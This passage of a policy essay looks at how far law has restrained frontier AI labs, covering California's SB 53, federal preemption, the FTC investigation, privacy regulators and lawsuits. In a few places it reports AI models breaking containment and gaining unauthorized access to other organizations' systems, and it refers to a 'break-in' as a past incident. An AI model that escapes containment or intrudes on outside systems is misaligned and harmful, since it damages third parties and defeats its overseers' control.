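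States also compete with labs for people who understand the technology. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on that report now works at OpenAI. Another co-author joined the California office that receives the labs' reports. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but a regulator with one full-time employee will struggle to question a lab's experts.

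The federal government has tried to override state AI laws more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On December 11, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so he needs Congress or a court to do it.

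Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026. A bipartisan group had drafted a Great American AI Act with disclosure requirements for leading models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. California and New York were still implementing their AI laws in November. But California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal statute could undo what the states have achieved.

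### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

A regulator can also use older laws. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that either company has broken the law.

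The FTC can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, so the agency could pursue a lab that advertised tests it had not run. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The unfairness test could cover a chatbot that exposes private conversations or harms children.

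Consumer law fits the most serious risks less well. A dangerous experiment inside a lab may not mislead any customers, and the FTC would struggle to show that a small chance of catastrophe is a likely injury to consumers. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. Instead it seeks an order, which can last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, and it can fine the company for breaking it. Such an order might restrain a lab more than SB 53 does. However, a lab can reduce its legal risk from broken promises by promising less.

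### Cases where law changed what a lab did

The clearest examples come from laws not written for frontier AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to keep their data out of training. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched Bard there a month later.

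Lawsuits may also have changed safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it introduced in September. OpenAI had other reasons to act, including bad publicity, but the timing suggests that the suit at least led it to introduce the controls sooner. Petrin lists several similar suits against AI companies.

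SB 53 has changed what labs publish, as Anthropic's compliance framework shows, but there is no comparable public evidence that it has delayed a model. A possible exception is OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some internal work on Astra, which Fortune (2026) reports had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. SB 53 was then in force and required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the company's lawyers may have insisted on the pause. But Bonta was already investigating OpenAI, and its managers had just seen what poor security could lead to, so it may have paused for those reasons instead. OpenAI has not publicly credited the law.

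Outsiders can more easily check the cases where law is credited with restraining a lab than those where corporate structure is. Italy's order against ChatGPT was public, and the date the service returned is known. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested may have involved more dangerous models, but the public knows only what the committee's chair said about them in court. The Italian order was narrow, since it dealt with privacy and ChatGPT stayed available in other countries.

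### Whether law has bound more than structure

Law has so far restrained the labs more visibly than their own structures have, but mostly through privacy, charity and consumer rules. The newer American laws mainly make labs disclose information and follow their own policies. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI's committee formally has more power than any official in California or New York, because it can halt a release. That power also depends partly on law, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI commit to it in 2025, which they could do only because OpenAI had chosen to be a charity.

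Financial and competitive pressure has weakened legislation about as reliably as it has weakened labs' voluntary promises. Audits, bans on unreasonably dangerous releases and larger fines were all dropped before the American laws took effect. Legislatures do seem better than corporate boards at recovering from a defeat. The OpenAI directors who lost in 2023 had no second attempt, while Wiener lost in 2024 and passed a weaker bill a year later. After the July break-in, OpenAI itself asked for that law to be tougher.

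From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish annual reports with anonymized information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If the state's report for 2026 contains no incidents, legislators will know that their definition of an incident excludes the events they most wanted to hear about.

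Bonta's lawsuit over the break-in could show whether a court will tell a lab how to run dangerous tests. A case under SB 53 would settle whether a lab can avoid following its own framework by calling the wording ambiguous. The most direct evidence that the law restrains labs would be an internal record showing that lawyers stopped a launch that managers wanted and investors expected, because the framework did not allow it. Prosecutors and the FTC can demand such records. If they find none after several years, the laws have probably changed what labs publish much more than what they release.
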